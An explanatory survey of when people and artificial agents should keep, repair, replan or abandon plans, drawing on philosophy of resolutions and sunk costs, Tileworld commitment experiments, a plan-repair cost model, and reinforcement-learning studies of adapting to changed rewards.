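Resolutions are intentions that are especially hard to change, and people usually make them because they expect their wants to change. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton argues that temptation often works by changing a person's judgement. A smoker who gives in has usually come to think that one more cigarette would be fine, rather than lighting up while thinking that she shouldn't. Liberman (2016) explains in *Reconsidering Resolutions* that Holton takes a resolution to be a pair of intentions. The smoker intends not to smoke, and she also intends not to reconsider that intention. If she never reconsiders, her judgement has no chance to shift.

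Sarah Paul and John Maier doubt that the second intention helps the smoker, since whatever tempts her to drop the first will tempt her to drop both. Liberman develops this objection using the principle that a reason for an end is an equally strong reason for the only rational means to it. The smoker can't rationally smoke while she still intends not to, so an apparent reason to smoke is also an apparent reason to reconsider that intention. Liberman proposes pairing the first intention with a desire instead of a second intention.

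These accounts give little support to ignoring new facts. The smoker expected the craving when she made her resolution and learns nothing new about cigarettes from it, whereas the traveller learns something new about the bridge from the unexpected flood. If the traveller had resolved that morning not to be put off by tiredness or a long queue, she could take the pass without breaking that resolution.

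The two cases overlap when news arrives during a temptation. Suppose the smoker is craving a cigarette when she reads that smoking is less harmful than doctors had thought. The report could be true, but she has reason to distrust her judgment of it while the craving lasts, so she would do better to reread it afterward. Her resolution gives her a reason to postpone the decision, but not to disbelieve the report.

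Brian Hedden reaches a similar position without special rules about how plans should persist over time. According to Liberman, Hedden suggests that a person may have evidence that her intentions are usually sensible and that she often reconsiders them because of temptation. It is then rational for her not to reconsider unless she has strong evidence that this case is different. A believable report that the river has flooded would be such evidence.

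### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choosers

The retirement saver plans to save but prefers to spend when the time comes. On Monday she can pay a fee of 10 for a scheme that will automatically save part of her wages, or she can leave the decision open. If she leaves it open, she chooses whether to save or spend when she is paid on Friday.

| What she does | Value on Monday's preferences | Value on Friday's preferences |
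|---|---|---|
| Joins the scheme | 90 | No choice left to make |
| Leaves it open and saves | 100 | 70 |
| Leaves it open and spends | 60 | 80 |

A myopic chooser takes whatever looks best at each stage and doesn't predict that her preferences will change. She leaves the decision open on Monday because she expects to save, then spends the money on Friday and gets an outcome worth 60 by her Monday preferences. A sophisticated chooser foresees that leaving the decision open would lead to 60, so she joins the scheme and gets 90. A resolute chooser leaves the decision open, saves on Friday because that was her plan, and gets 100 without paying the fee.

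Edward McClennen set out the idea of resolute choice in a 1990 book. Liberman describes McClennen's resolute chooser as committing to the plan that seems best at the start, then following it whether or not it still seems best. On a literal reading, she would have to ignore new facts as well as temptation. Suppose she learns on Thursday that the retirement fund has collapsed and that anything she pays in will be lost. Saving is now worth 0 even by Monday's preferences, and spending is still worth 60. If she saves anyway, she acts against the preferences her resolve was meant to protect.

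She can avoid this by being resolute about a policy, such as "save on Friday unless the fund fails". The sophisticated chooser may be in a worse position, because binding herself against temptation also prevents her from responding to news. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the scheme, a saver must give a month's notice to leave, so Friday's money still goes into the failed fund.

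Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is a harder test of how far resoluteness should go. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She will have the money before it is time to drink, so by then she has nothing to gain from drinking. But if she knows she won't drink it, it is hard to see how she can intend to. McClennen and David Gauthier hold that a rational agent deliberates in the way that serves her best overall, and so intends to drink the toxin and then drinks it. Bratman thinks drinking it would be silly.

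Even in this puzzle, she learns nothing in the afternoon that she didn't expect at midnight. If she found out in the morning that the toxin was deadly, McClennen's argument wouldn't require her to drink it, because he defends only policies that both her earlier and later selves can expect to benefit from.

Bratman tests for temptation differently, by asking whether the person will regret changing her plan once the temptation has passed. The saver who spends her wages will probably regret it. The traveller who takes the pass at p = 0.2 has no such reason for regret, so the test doesn't require her to keep to the bridge. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman question whether resisting temptation requires a plan at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think someone surfing the web instead of writing a memo has to stop early enough to finish the memo, but doesn't need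 to stop at a time she fixed beforehand.

### Whether past effort is a reason

The traveller may also want to keep her plan because of what she has already put into it, though the standard view is that this is no reason to keep it. Steele (1996) derives this view from the idea of opportunity cost, which is what someone gives up by taking one action instead of the next best. Her decision should depend only on costs she can still avoid, which excludes sunk costs.

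Doody (2020), in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, gives a test for whether someone is honouring a sunk cost. Suppose someone has paid $100 for an opera ticket but would now rather stay at home. If she goes, but would have stayed at home if she had found the ticket in the street, she is honouring the $100. By this test, the traveller who keeps to the bridge at p = 0.3 once she has a permit isn't honouring the permit's cost, because she would do the same if the permit had cost her nothing.

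Past spending can still be evidence. The forum post *Proxy measures, sunk costs, and Chesterton's fence* points out that what someone paid for a thing reflects how valuable she thought it was, and she may have known more then than she does now. If the traveller finds a receipt for a 500 permit and can't remember why she bought it, she should wonder whether the bridge has some advantage she has forgotten. But if she remembers that she bought it because she believed the bridge was open, the receipt is no further evidence once she hears about the flood.

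Kelly (2004), in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past*, defends a stronger connection with the past. According to Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004), he mainly argues that a present action can redeem past ones, because an action's value depends partly on what happens later. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), he notes that someone may want other people's sacrifices for a good cause not to have been in vain.

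Suppose the traveller's brother gave up weeks of wages to buy her permit, and it would be worth an extra v to her if she crossed the bridge and his sacrifice had served its purpose. With the permit in hand, the bridge plan is now worth

50 + 40p + vp

and the pass is still worth 60. At p = 0.2, she should go to the bridge if v is at least 10. At p = 0.05, v has to be at least 160, and if she is certain that the bridge is shut, no value of v is enough. Her brother's sacrifice gives her a reason to continue only so far as continuing might succeed.

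This kind of reason can also be dangerous. In a war, each death strengthens the reason to fight on, because a victory would redeem more deaths. But further deaths may also be in vain, and anyone who counts past deaths as a reason to continue has to count that risk too.

Kauppinen (2020), in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, accepts that it is irrational to honour a cost that is truly sunk. If someone has paid $120 to see one band and then gets a free ticket for a band she prefers, she should use the free ticket. But he argues that a past investment isn't sunk if the person can still change how much it is worth to her. He imagines a biologist who has spent nine years on a successful campaign against feeding a company's modified maize to cattle. The company now offers her a well-funded laboratory, but if she accepts, she must stop campaigning and the company will undo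 what she achieved. Kauppinen thinks she has a self-interested reason to refuse, even if a pill could make her forget the campaign.

One objection is that nothing she does now can change the past nine years. Kauppinen replies that later events can change what earlier ones amounted to. In 1618, for example, nobody could have known that the Thirty Years War had begun. The reply shows that the significance of her work can change, but this affects her own welfare only if what becomes of a person's past efforts can make her life go better or worse. Someone who thinks welfare consists entirely of experiences will deny that it can.

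Doody instead argues from how people want their lives to look. He says someone suffers "diachronic misfortune" when her choices over time leave her with an outcome she likes less than one she could have had by choosing differently. If she stays home with a $100 opera ticket, everyone can see that something went wrong, but if she goes, she can tell others, and perhaps herself, that she wanted to see the opera all along.

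This would explain why people feel a pull to honour some past costs but not others. Nobody who has rented an expensive raincoat wants to wear it on a sunny day, because wearing it wouldn't hide the fact that renting it was a waste. Doody also uses this comparison to argue that the pull doesn't come from a general tendency to follow plans. Someone may have bought an opera ticket only to have the option of going, just as she rented the raincoat only in case it rained. Neither plan requires her to use what she paid for, yet she feels a pull to go to the opera and none to wear the raincoat.

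Doody thinks it can be reasonable to act on this pull. Because people depend on working together, they have come to care about looking like reliable partners for its own sake. But a desire with a good explanation can still sometimes be a poor guide, as he recognises when he compares this one to the taste for sugar. The desire also favours a stale plan most when other people can't tell that the plan has failed. If the traveller goes to the bridge to hide her mistake, she may preserve her reputation, but she also keeps the news about the bridge from people who could use it.

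Some people keep themselves to a plan by relying on their reluctance to waste money. As Doody notes, someone who wants to exercise more may buy an expensive gym membership because she knows that having paid for it will make her go. This can be sensible even if honouring sunk costs is irrational. But it has the same drawback as the savings scheme, because she will also feel pushed to go when she has injured her knee.

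### How far a habit can justify a stale plan

Saving effort is the most general reason not to reopen a plan, and it applies even when the agent has no reputation to protect and no past to redeem. Formal models can be used to work out when an agent should reconsider, but a simple count is enough to show how a good habit can lead to a bad choice. Suppose that over many years the traveller hears 100 rumours about the bridge on her way to buy permits. She takes in each one, but working out what it means for her route takes effort worth 3 units. If she thought them all through, ten would send her to the pass, gaining her 12 units each time. Twenty of the 100 rumours come from people who have seen the bridge that day, and these include eight of the ten that would send her to the pass.

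| Her habit | Cost of thinking | Gain from switching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop to think | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop for every rumour | 300 | 120 | −180 |
| Stop only for people who have seen the bridge | 60 | 96 | 36 |

She does best if she stops to think only when she hears from people who have seen the bridge. She then misses two second-hand rumours that should have changed her plan, and each time she ends up 9 worse off than if she had stopped. Ignoring them is still reasonable, because she can't tell them apart from the other 78 without stopping, and stopping for a second-hand rumour loses her 3 and gains her only 0.3 on average.

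The right habit depends on how much she could lose by missing an important rumour. If the bridge were so dangerous that she lost more than 120 each time she missed one, she would do better to stop for every rumour.

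## When to repair, replan or give up: models and simulated agents

The traveller's habit of stopping only for people who have seen the bridge follows a general rule: an agent should rethink a plan when it expects to gain more than it spends on rethinking. At p = 0.2 with the permit already bought, for example, she shouldn't spend 3 on rethinking her route to gain 2. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, credit the statistician I. J. Good with distinguishing this "type II" rationality from the ordinary kind in the 1960s. An agent with type II rationality still picks the choice with the highest expected utility, but it also counts what it spends on thinking.

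### Thinking as an action

In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the rule into a procedure by treating a piece of thinking as an action. The agent always has a default action, which for an agent with a plan is the next step of that plan. Before taking it, the agent estimates the value of each piece of thinking it could do instead:

value of thinking = expected improvement in what it does next − cost of the time spent

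If any of these values is above zero, the agent does the most valuable piece of thinking. Otherwise it takes the default action.

An agent can't know how much thinking will improve its plan until it has done the thinking, so it has to estimate the improvement from experience, such as how often similar news changed its plan and by how much. The estimate also has to be quick, or the agent will take longer to decide whether to think than it would to think. Russell and Wefald therefore let the agent judge one piece of thinking at a time, as if it would act immediately afterwards.

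This shortcut can go wrong. Suppose the traveller can look up how far the river has risen and how high the bridge stands, at a cost of 2 each. Neither figure alone would change her route, but the two together would gain her 10 on average. Looking up both is worth 10 − 4 = 6, but judged one at a time, each lookup is worth −2, so she would make neither.

Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999), in *Robots with the Best of Intentions*, use a simpler standard. They call an agent optimal if it deliberates exactly when doing so would change its intentions. But this ignores how much the change is worth. If the traveller has the permit and p is 0.2, she would change her route if she thought about it, so by this standard she should think, even though she would end up 1 worse off.

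It is also hard for an agent to know in advance whether it will change its mind. After visiting room B, Milou, the crisp-collecting robot, goes back to room A and finds the main door still closed. The adequacy score drops again, and the deliberating program reconsiders. This time Milou has no other errand to do first, so it keeps its intention and goes through the cluttered corridor. Reconsidering changed nothing, but the program had no other way to determine that it should keep the intention. Parsons and colleagues saved the program some work by delaying the score slightly, which gives the navigation system time to look for another route first. They had not yet given the program any way to detect new opportunities, such as an open door that offers a shortcut.

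### Bold and cautious agents

In 1990, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette described Tileworld, a simulated grid world in which researchers can test how often an agent should reconsider its plans as the world changes faster or slower. The agent avoids obstacles and scores points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear at random, at a rate the experimenter sets. A hole may therefore vanish while the agent is on its way there, or a better one may open up nearby.

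David Kinny and Michael Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents that reconsidered their plans more or less often. A bold agent finishes its plan before it reconsiders, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. They found that commitment to a plan can help an agent, and that an agent's score depended on how fast the world changed, how much the agent could see and how reliably its actions worked.

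Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* replicated the result in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel, could stockpile tiles, and scored more for a tile that matched the shape of its hole. Her agents ignored new options that conflicted with their current plan, unless an option looked important enough to override this filter. She tested 14 filter strengths, ranging from a highly committed agent that seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan to one that stopped to weigh every change it noticed. She ran 51 trials of each filter strength at each of 11 speeds, for a total of 7,854 runs. Each run lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time an agent takes to move one square.

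The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every speed. The gap was widest at intermediate speeds and wasn't statistically significant at the slowest or the fastest. In the slowest world, scores varied widely because an agent sometimes got lucky and completed every task. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly every task.

Pollack explains the peak by two opposing effects that both grow with speed. In a faster world, an agent meets more new options and has less time to weigh them, so it gains more by ignoring them. But it also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so it loses more when it ignores a good option. A stronger filter improved performance only within a certain range, outside which strengthening or weakening it further made no difference.

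Schut and Wooldridge found a different pattern when they varied planning time separately from the speed of the world. They used a 20 × 20 grid without tiles, where an agent scores just by reaching a hole. Each hole lasted 240 to 960 world steps. The world advanced 1 to 80 steps for each move the agent made, and planning took the agent 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps.

When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds, but the cautious agent overtook it once the world advanced about 28 steps for each move an agent made. At that speed a hole lasts roughly 9 to 34 moves, so an agent that sets off across the grid may well arrive too late. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's performance dropped most, because it made a new plan after every move.

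In Pollack's experiment, weighing options always took time, which may be why commitment helped there even in worlds that changed quickly. Her committed agents could also respond to an option if it was important enough, which a fully bold agent can't do. The speed of change alone therefore doesn't determine which kind of agent will do better.

It is puzzling that the cautious agent does worse than the bold one in a slowly changing world when planning takes no time. Schut and Wooldridge say this fits the intuition that an agent should stick to a plan while the world is unlikely to change. That explains why a cautious agent would gain little, but not why it would do worse. If checking a plan takes no time, an agent that finds its plan is still the best should lose nothing by checking. The cautious agent's lower score may depend on some detail of the simulation, such as how it chose between equally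 close holes.

### An agent that chooses when to reconsider

Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent, which applies Russell and Wefald's procedure as it goes along instead of keeping to one level of commitment. In Tileworld it reconsiders when

distance to its chosen hole > average distance to a square ÷ expected number of new holes

The right-hand side roughly estimates the distance to the nearest new hole. Suppose the agent is 6 moves from its chosen hole, and the average square is 10 moves away. If it expects that one hole has appeared since it last deliberated, it estimates 10 moves and keeps going. If it expects two, it estimates 5 and stops to choose again. When it is 1 move from its hole, it keeps going unless it expects more than ten new ones.

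When planning took no time, the adaptive agent outperformed both the bold and the cautious agent at every speed. As planning took longer, its score came very close to the bold agent's. Schut and Wooldridge still consider it the better agent because it made far fewer moves. Their measure of effectiveness doesn't count moves, so whether the adaptive agent is better depends on whether the number of moves matters.

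The adaptive agent kept to its plans less when the world changed faster and when planning took longer. The second result is surprising, because an agent should think less often when thinking takes longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change in the world while the agent plans. Also, their general rule subtracts planning time, but their Tileworld formula does not. Longer planning therefore only increases the number of new holes the agent expects, which makes it reconsider sooner.

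The agent needs to know how quickly holes appear, and Schut and Wooldridge give it this rate, which stays constant. They proposed that later agents learn the rate themselves. An agent given the wrong rate would check too often or too rarely, even if it applied the formula perfectly.

These experiments rank agents against one another but don't measure how far each falls short of the best possible policy. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, tried to measure this by computing complete policies for the simplified Tileworld. On an n × n grid, the agent can be in n² places, and each square may or may not contain a hole, so a complete policy has to cover n² × 2^(n²) situations. That is about a million for a 4 × 4 grid, 839 million for 5 × 5 and 10¹²³ for 20 × 20.

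Simari and Parsons therefore used approximations. In some, the agent considered only the one, two or three closest holes. This can lead to poor choices, for example when two holes are equally close but only one has other holes around it. Another approximation joined the solutions for four 4 × 4 grids into a 7 × 7 window that moved with the agent.

On a 7 × 7 grid, these approximate policies scored higher than an agent that planned for one hole at a time and reconsidered its plan adaptively, but on a 20 × 20 grid they scored lower. Planning for every situation in advance therefore worked well when the world was small enough for the approximation to capture most of what mattered.

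### How much of the plan to change

Once an agent decides that its plan needs changing, it can repair the plan or make a new one. Tewari reports that Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler proved in 1995 that reusing an old plan is, in the worst case, no easier than planning from scratch. Changing the old plan as little as possible can be even harder, because the agent has to rule out every working plan that would keep more of the old one, whereas an agent planning from scratch can stop at the first plan that works.

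This theorem concerns the hardest problems, and repair can still be faster on ordinary ones. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, in *Plan stability*, compared repair with replanning in experiments published in 2006. According to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), they showed that repair could produce new plans faster and with fewer changes. On one set of problems, called DriverLog-Time, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, and replanning changed 66.0%. (Tewari gives these figures.)

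The advantage of repair also grew with the size of the problem, perhaps because repair mostly deals with the damaged part of a plan, while replanning solves the whole problem again.

An agent sometimes does better to change most of its plan. When the traveller hears about the ferry, she gains by discarding almost all of the bridge plan. But Fox and colleagues value stability, meaning how similar the new plan is to the old one, because people and other agents rely on a plan they have been told about. To choose between repair and replanning, an agent has to weigh this reliance against the quality of the new plan and the work of making it.

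### Three payoffs

Tewari's model, in a paper dated November 2026, puts all of this into one calculation. Suppose the traveller now works as a guide and has arranged a tour with ten stages, some of which fall through. Let V be the value of the best tour she could still run. Her three choices are worth

- repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ n δ_R(d)
- replan: V − c_P − σ n δ_P
- abandon: W

Here d is the depth of the damage, meaning the share of the plan that it affects. Δ(d) is how much worse the repaired tour is than the best one, and c_R(d) and c_P are the costs of working out a repair and a new plan. The tour has n stages, and δ_R(d) and δ_P measure how much of it a repair and a new plan would change. Each unit of change costs σ to the innkeepers, drivers and guests who relied on the plan. W is the value of the outside option, such as selling the tour to another guide.

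Let V be 100 and W be 75. A repaired tour is worse than the best one by 20d, and working out the repair takes away another 10d. Making a new plan takes away 12. Repair changes 2d units of the tour, and replanning changes 8.

| Price per unit of change (σ) | Repair | Replan | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 − 30d | 88 | Repair if d is below 0.4, otherwise replan |
| 1 | 100 − 32d | 80 | Repair if d is below about 0.63, otherwise replan |
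| 2 | 100 − 34d | 72 | Repair if d is below about 0.74, otherwise abandon |

In each row she should repair damage up to a threshold and do something else beyond it. Tewari proves that this holds if repair becomes steadily more costly and disruptive as the damage deepens, and if repairing a completely ruined plan is no better than starting again. A higher price on disruption raises the threshold, because replanning disturbs more of the tour than repair does.

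When the penalty is 3 or more, repair beats replanning no matter how deep the damage is. Tewari calls this stability lock-in. The agent would still give up after deep enough damage, because the model adds no penalty for the arrangements she breaks by abandoning the tour, unless W accounts for them.

Some of these costs don't depend on how much of the plan she changes. Suppose the tour company charges 5 to approve any revised plan. The fee lowers the value of repair and replanning equally, so the threshold between them stays the same, but it makes abandoning the tour more attractive.

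The paper is a single-author preprint. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that focuses on AI, and discloses that this subject may affect the value of his investments. He tested the propositions only with his own numerical checks, which included 1.6 million evaluations of the basic model and found no violations. Such checks can reveal algebra mistakes, but they can't show that real agents have costs of the assumed kind.

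Tewari also compares the model with Fox and colleagues' results and with a 2026 benchmark of travel-planning agents, but doesn't fit any numbers to either. The 8.9% and 66.0% support his assumption that repair changes less of a plan than replanning does, but they don't test his conclusion about when an agent should choose each.

### How far the damage spreads

A broken action can affect later actions that depend on it. If the guide's boat is cancelled, for example, she may not reach the island in time for the walk, or the inn after the walk. Tewari counts the broken action together with everything that depends on it, directly or through other actions. If each action is equally likely to break, the average number affected is

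1 + R(G)/n

where G is the network of dependencies, n is the number of actions, and R(G) is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other.

If each of the guide's ten stages depends on all the earlier ones, there are 45 dependent pairs, and losing one stage affects an average of 1 + 45/10 = 5.5 stages. A direct count gives the same average, since losing the first stage affects all ten, losing the second affects nine, and so on down to one. If she instead arranges the tour as five independent outings of two stages each, there are 5 dependent pairs, and the average is 1 + 5/10 = 1.5.

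With σ = 0, the threshold in her example is 0.4, or four of the ten stages. In the serial tour, she should replan if any of the first six stages breaks and repair if one of the last three does. If the seventh breaks, she can do either. With five separate outings, a single broken stage never affects more than two stages, so she should always repair.

The formula gives the number of stages she has to check, which may be more than the number she has to change. If the boat is cancelled but another leaves at the same time, the rest of the day can go ahead as planned. She also can't add up the figures when several stages break at once. In the serial tour, losing the first stage affects ten stages and losing the second affects nine, but losing both affects only ten.

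To use the threshold, she has to know how deep the damage is. Suppose σ is 0, and she has heard that a problem affects either 10% or 70% of the tour, with equal probability. Repairing would be worth 97 or 79, an average of 88, which is the same as replanning. If she first makes calls to find out how deep the damage is, she can repair if it is shallow (worth 97) and replan if it is deep (worth 88). That averages 92.5, so the calls are worth up to 4.5.

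She would replan whether the damage affects 50% or 90% of the tour, so if those are the only possibilities, the calls would not improve her decision. Always replanning without checking may therefore be a good policy where damage is usually extensive and a new plan is better than giving up.

### When replanning is free

Tewari expects language models to make replanning very easy. In the guide's example, suppose replanning subtracts 0 instead of 12 from a plan's value, and σ is also 0. A new plan is then worth the full 100, while repair is worth 100 − 30d, which is less after any damage. She should therefore make a new plan every time something goes wrong.

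This changes if other people rely on the tour. Suppose the damage affects half of it. The repaired tour is 10 worse than the best one, working out the repair costs 5, and repair changes 7 fewer units of the plan than replanning does. Repair is then the better choice if

7σ ≥ 15

or σ is at least about 2.14. When a new plan costs 12, the right-hand side is only 3, and a price of about 0.43 is enough.

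In this model, an agent has two reasons to repair a plan even when it could find a better one: repair saves planning work and avoids disrupting others. If replanning took no work, only the second reason would remain. William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati had argued informally in 2005 that the usual reasons for preserving a plan depend on the presence of other agents.

An agent that pursues only its own objective may then replan constantly and leave everyone else to deal with the changes. Tewari suggests that designers penalize the agent for each change, by an amount that reflects the burden on the people and systems that depend on the plan. The right penalty is hard to find. Tewari's model takes σ as given rather than deriving it from how those people and systems respond.

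The conclusion also depends on how reliable the new plans are. Suppose free replanning works only 80% of the time, and the guide otherwise has to sell the tour for 75. With σ at 0, replanning is now worth

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 75 = 95

so if repair is certain to work, she should repair any damage that affects less than a sixth of the tour. A planner that costs nothing to run can still be expensive if it often fails. Repair may also be free for shallow damage, and then she has nothing to gain by replanning.

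The model leaves out changes in what the agent wants. The saver tempted to spend her wages has a reason to keep her plan even if nobody else relies on it and she could make another in an instant. Bratman's argument about governing one's own life also concerns a single person. Tewari's result covers only the reasons for commitment that come from the effort plans take and how good they are when the goal is fixed.

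### Plans that still work

So far the guide has had to respond because part of her plan was impossible. But a stale plan may still be workable, as the bridge plan was, so an agent can also carry on with it. Tewari covers this case in a second model, where each change in the world makes the plan fit slightly less well and raises the cost of following it.

If every revision carries a fixed minimum penalty, the agent should tolerate a small mismatch. It may then keep following a plan that it would not choose if it were starting afresh, which Tewari calls commitment hysteresis. An example is the traveller who keeps to the bridge at p = 0.2 because she already has her permit.

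How long a revised plan will last also matters. Suppose switching to a new tour would gain the guide 2 units of value a day but lose her 6 at the start. She should switch if the new tour will stay better for more than three days. If the weather will disrupt her plans again after two days, she would lose 6 units and gain only 4.

In 22 of 25 randomly chosen versions of the model, Tewari found that the more often disruptions came, the more mismatch the agent should tolerate before revising. In two versions the frequency made no difference, and in one the effect was slightly reversed. He doesn't claim to have proved the result in general. The Tileworld runs in which the cautious agent overtook the bold one in fast worlds don't contradict it, because planning carried no penalty in those runs. Tewari's agent also has no reason to tolerate a mismatch when revising carries no penalty.

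Tewari also assumes that each repair leaves the plan a little more awkward to follow, and calls the accumulated burden patch debt. Suppose something upsets the guide's tour every four days, and she has to respond each time. A repair costs her 1 and a new plan costs 6. Each repair since the last new plan adds 0.5 to the daily cost of running the tour.

Over the four days that follow, the first repair costs her 1 + 2 = 3, the second 1 + 4 = 5 and the third 1 + 6 = 7, while a new plan always costs 6. If she considers only those four days, she will repair twice and then replan, at an average cost of 14/3, or about 4.67, per disruption. Replanning at every second disruption would lower the average to 9/2, or 4.5, because a new plan also reduces the cost of the next repair.

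Tewari proves that an agent should eventually stop repairing its plan and rebuild it if patch debt can grow large enough to outweigh the extra effort of a new plan. If the debt levels off before then, the agent may do best to keep patching forever. The proof assumes that repairs never make a plan simpler. A guide who drops an awkward connection from her plan while fixing something else may have less patch debt afterwards, and the number of past repairs would then be a poor indicator of when she should start again.

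## Experiments on whether learning algorithms revise their plans

The guide can work out whether to repair her tour because she knows what each stage is worth and which other stages depend on it. A reinforcement learner, a program that learns how to act from the rewards it receives, starts without this knowledge. How quickly it later revises its plan depends on what it has stored.

A model-free learner relies on cached values, which it adjusts after each step to fit what happened. A model-based learner calculates values from a world model, which here also includes the rewards.

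### A corridor of five squares

Suppose an agent at square 1 of a five-square corridor can walk to square 5 for a reward of 10 or take a side exit at square 1 for a reward of 6. After many walks to square 5, a model-free agent has a cached value of 10 for walking on from every square.

Then the reward at the end drops to 2. After each step, the agent replaces the value of the square it just left with that step's reward plus the cached value of the next square.

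| Walks since the change | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The change in value moves back one square per walk, so the agent needs five walks before it takes the side exit. It couldn't have known about the change before the first walk, but on the next four it earns 2 each time instead of the 6 from the side exit, losing 16 in total. Most learners also move each value only part of the way toward its new estimate, because rewards can vary by chance. If this agent moved its values halfway, it would need nine walks just to bring the value of square 1 down to 6.

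Some model-free methods, such as Sarsa(λ), speed this up by adjusting the estimated values of all the squares the agent recently walked through, but they still can't correct the value of a square the agent hasn't visited since the change.

A model-based agent records that the reward at the end is now 2 and recalculates the value of each square in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. This takes five short calculations and no walking. If it worked forwards from square 1 instead, it would need five rounds, or 25 calculations. If someone had put the agent down at square 5 to see the new reward, it could take the side exit the next time it was at square 1, as long as it had done the calculations by then.

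### Blocked paths and shortcuts

In 1990 Richard Sutton described Dyna, a method that combines cached values with a world model. Between real steps, a Dyna agent picks a situation and an action it has tried there before, looks up the result in its model, and updates the cached value as if it had just taken that step. In the corridor, one real walk corrects square 5. If the agent then picks squares at random, it needs 20 imagined steps on average to correct the others, because it has to pick 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order and each takes five picks on average.

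Sutton tested Dyna in two mazes that changed partway through, and he and Andrew Barto describe them in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. In the blocking maze, the agent learns a short route around the right-hand end of a wall. After 1,000 steps, the experimenter closes that route and opens a longer one on the left. The agent walks into the new obstacle, records it in its model, and lowers the values along the old route. After some wandering, it finds the route on the left.

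In the shortcut maze, the agent first learned a long route on the left. After 3,000 steps, the experimenter opened a shorter route on the right without changing the old one. The ordinary Dyna agent never switched to the shortcut.

An agent finds a new obstacle on its route by carrying out its plan, but this won't reveal a new shortcut elsewhere. The agent's model still has a wall where the shortcut is, so its simulated steps keep reinforcing the long route, and the more it plans, the less likely it is to go and look. Its plan isn't stale in the strict sense, because the long route is still the best one according to its model. The agent misses the shortcut because it doesn't explore, like a farmer who never tries a new crop.

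Sutton's remedy was to add a bonus to the imagined reward for any action the agent hasn't tried recently. The bonus is κ√τ, where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried the action and κ is a small constant. With κ at 0.01, the bonus is 0.1 after 100 steps and 1 after 10,000. Planning passes the bonus back to earlier steps on the route, as it does with any other reward, so the agent will eventually make a whole trip to test a wall. This agent found the shortcut, but in a maze that never changed, those trips would be wasted.

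Prioritized sweeping, which Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson published in 1993, improves the order of the calculations. When a situation's value changes, the agent looks up which situations lead to it and puts them in a queue, with the largest expected changes first. In the corridor, the drop in value at square 5 puts square 4 in the queue, updating square 4 adds square 3, and so on. The agent needs four imagined steps instead of about 20. The method spreads information the agent already has, so on its own it doesn't help find a shortcut.

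### Storing where a route leads

Peter Dayan's successor representation, also from 1993, stores how often the agent expects to visit each later state. It calculates the value of a state s as

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

where M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to state s′ after starting from s, usually with less weight on later visits, and R(s′) is the reward there.

In the corridor, the agent expects to visit square 5 once. When it learns that the reward at square 5 is 2, it multiplies its expected visits by the rewards again and immediately gets a value of 2 for square 1. But if a wall closes off square 5, the expected visits stored for square 1 still include it. The agent then has to correct them by walking through the corridor, much as the model-free agent corrects its values.

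The stored visits also depend on the agent's past choices. Suppose the corridor ends in a fork, with a reward of 5 on the left and nothing on the right, and the agent has always turned left. If the reward on the right rises to 20, its stored visits from square 1 still lead only to the left. It therefore values the corridor at 5 and takes the side exit for 6, although it could get 20 by following the corridor and turning right.

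| Method | The reward at the end falls | The path closes near the end | A shortcut opens elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step cached values | Start is stale until the agent has walked through repeatedly | Start is stale until the agent has walked through repeatedly | Agent finds it only by chance |
| Dyna | Start is correct after enough imagined steps | Start is correct after enough imagined steps | Agent needs a reason to explore, such as the bonus |
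| Prioritized sweeping | Start is correct after a few imagined steps | Start is correct after a few imagined steps | Agent needs a reason to explore |
| Successor representation | Start is correct at once if the best choices on the way are the same | Start is stale until the agent relearns where it will go | Agent finds it only by chance |

The columns for the reward and the closed path assume that the agent has already seen the change.

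### The Local Change Adaptation test

A good score in a game that never changes doesn't show whether a program is model-based or model-free, because both kinds of learner can score well with enough practice. To tell them apart, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test in *The LoCA Regret*, based on experiments with people and animals.

The agent moves around an area with a reward at each end. A run finishes when it reaches either one.

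1. The agent trains all over the area. The reward at T1 is 4, and the reward at T2 is 2.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent now trains only in a small zone around T1, which it can't leave.
3. The agent trains all over the area again, with T1 still at 1. The experimenters regularly pause its training, start it near the middle, and check whether it goes to T2.

The simplest version uses a 25-by-4 grid and reduces a reward's value by 3% for each step of delay, so a reward loses half its value in about 23 steps. The agent should therefore head for T1 from almost anywhere in phase 1 and for T2 from almost anywhere in phase 3, even though only one reward has changed.

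The test keeps the agent near T1 in phase 2 so that it learns the new reward but gets no new experience of the other squares. If it then heads for T2 at the start of phase 3, it must have worked out the consequences for those squares itself. If it could have walked around freely in phase 2, it might have relearned their values from experience.

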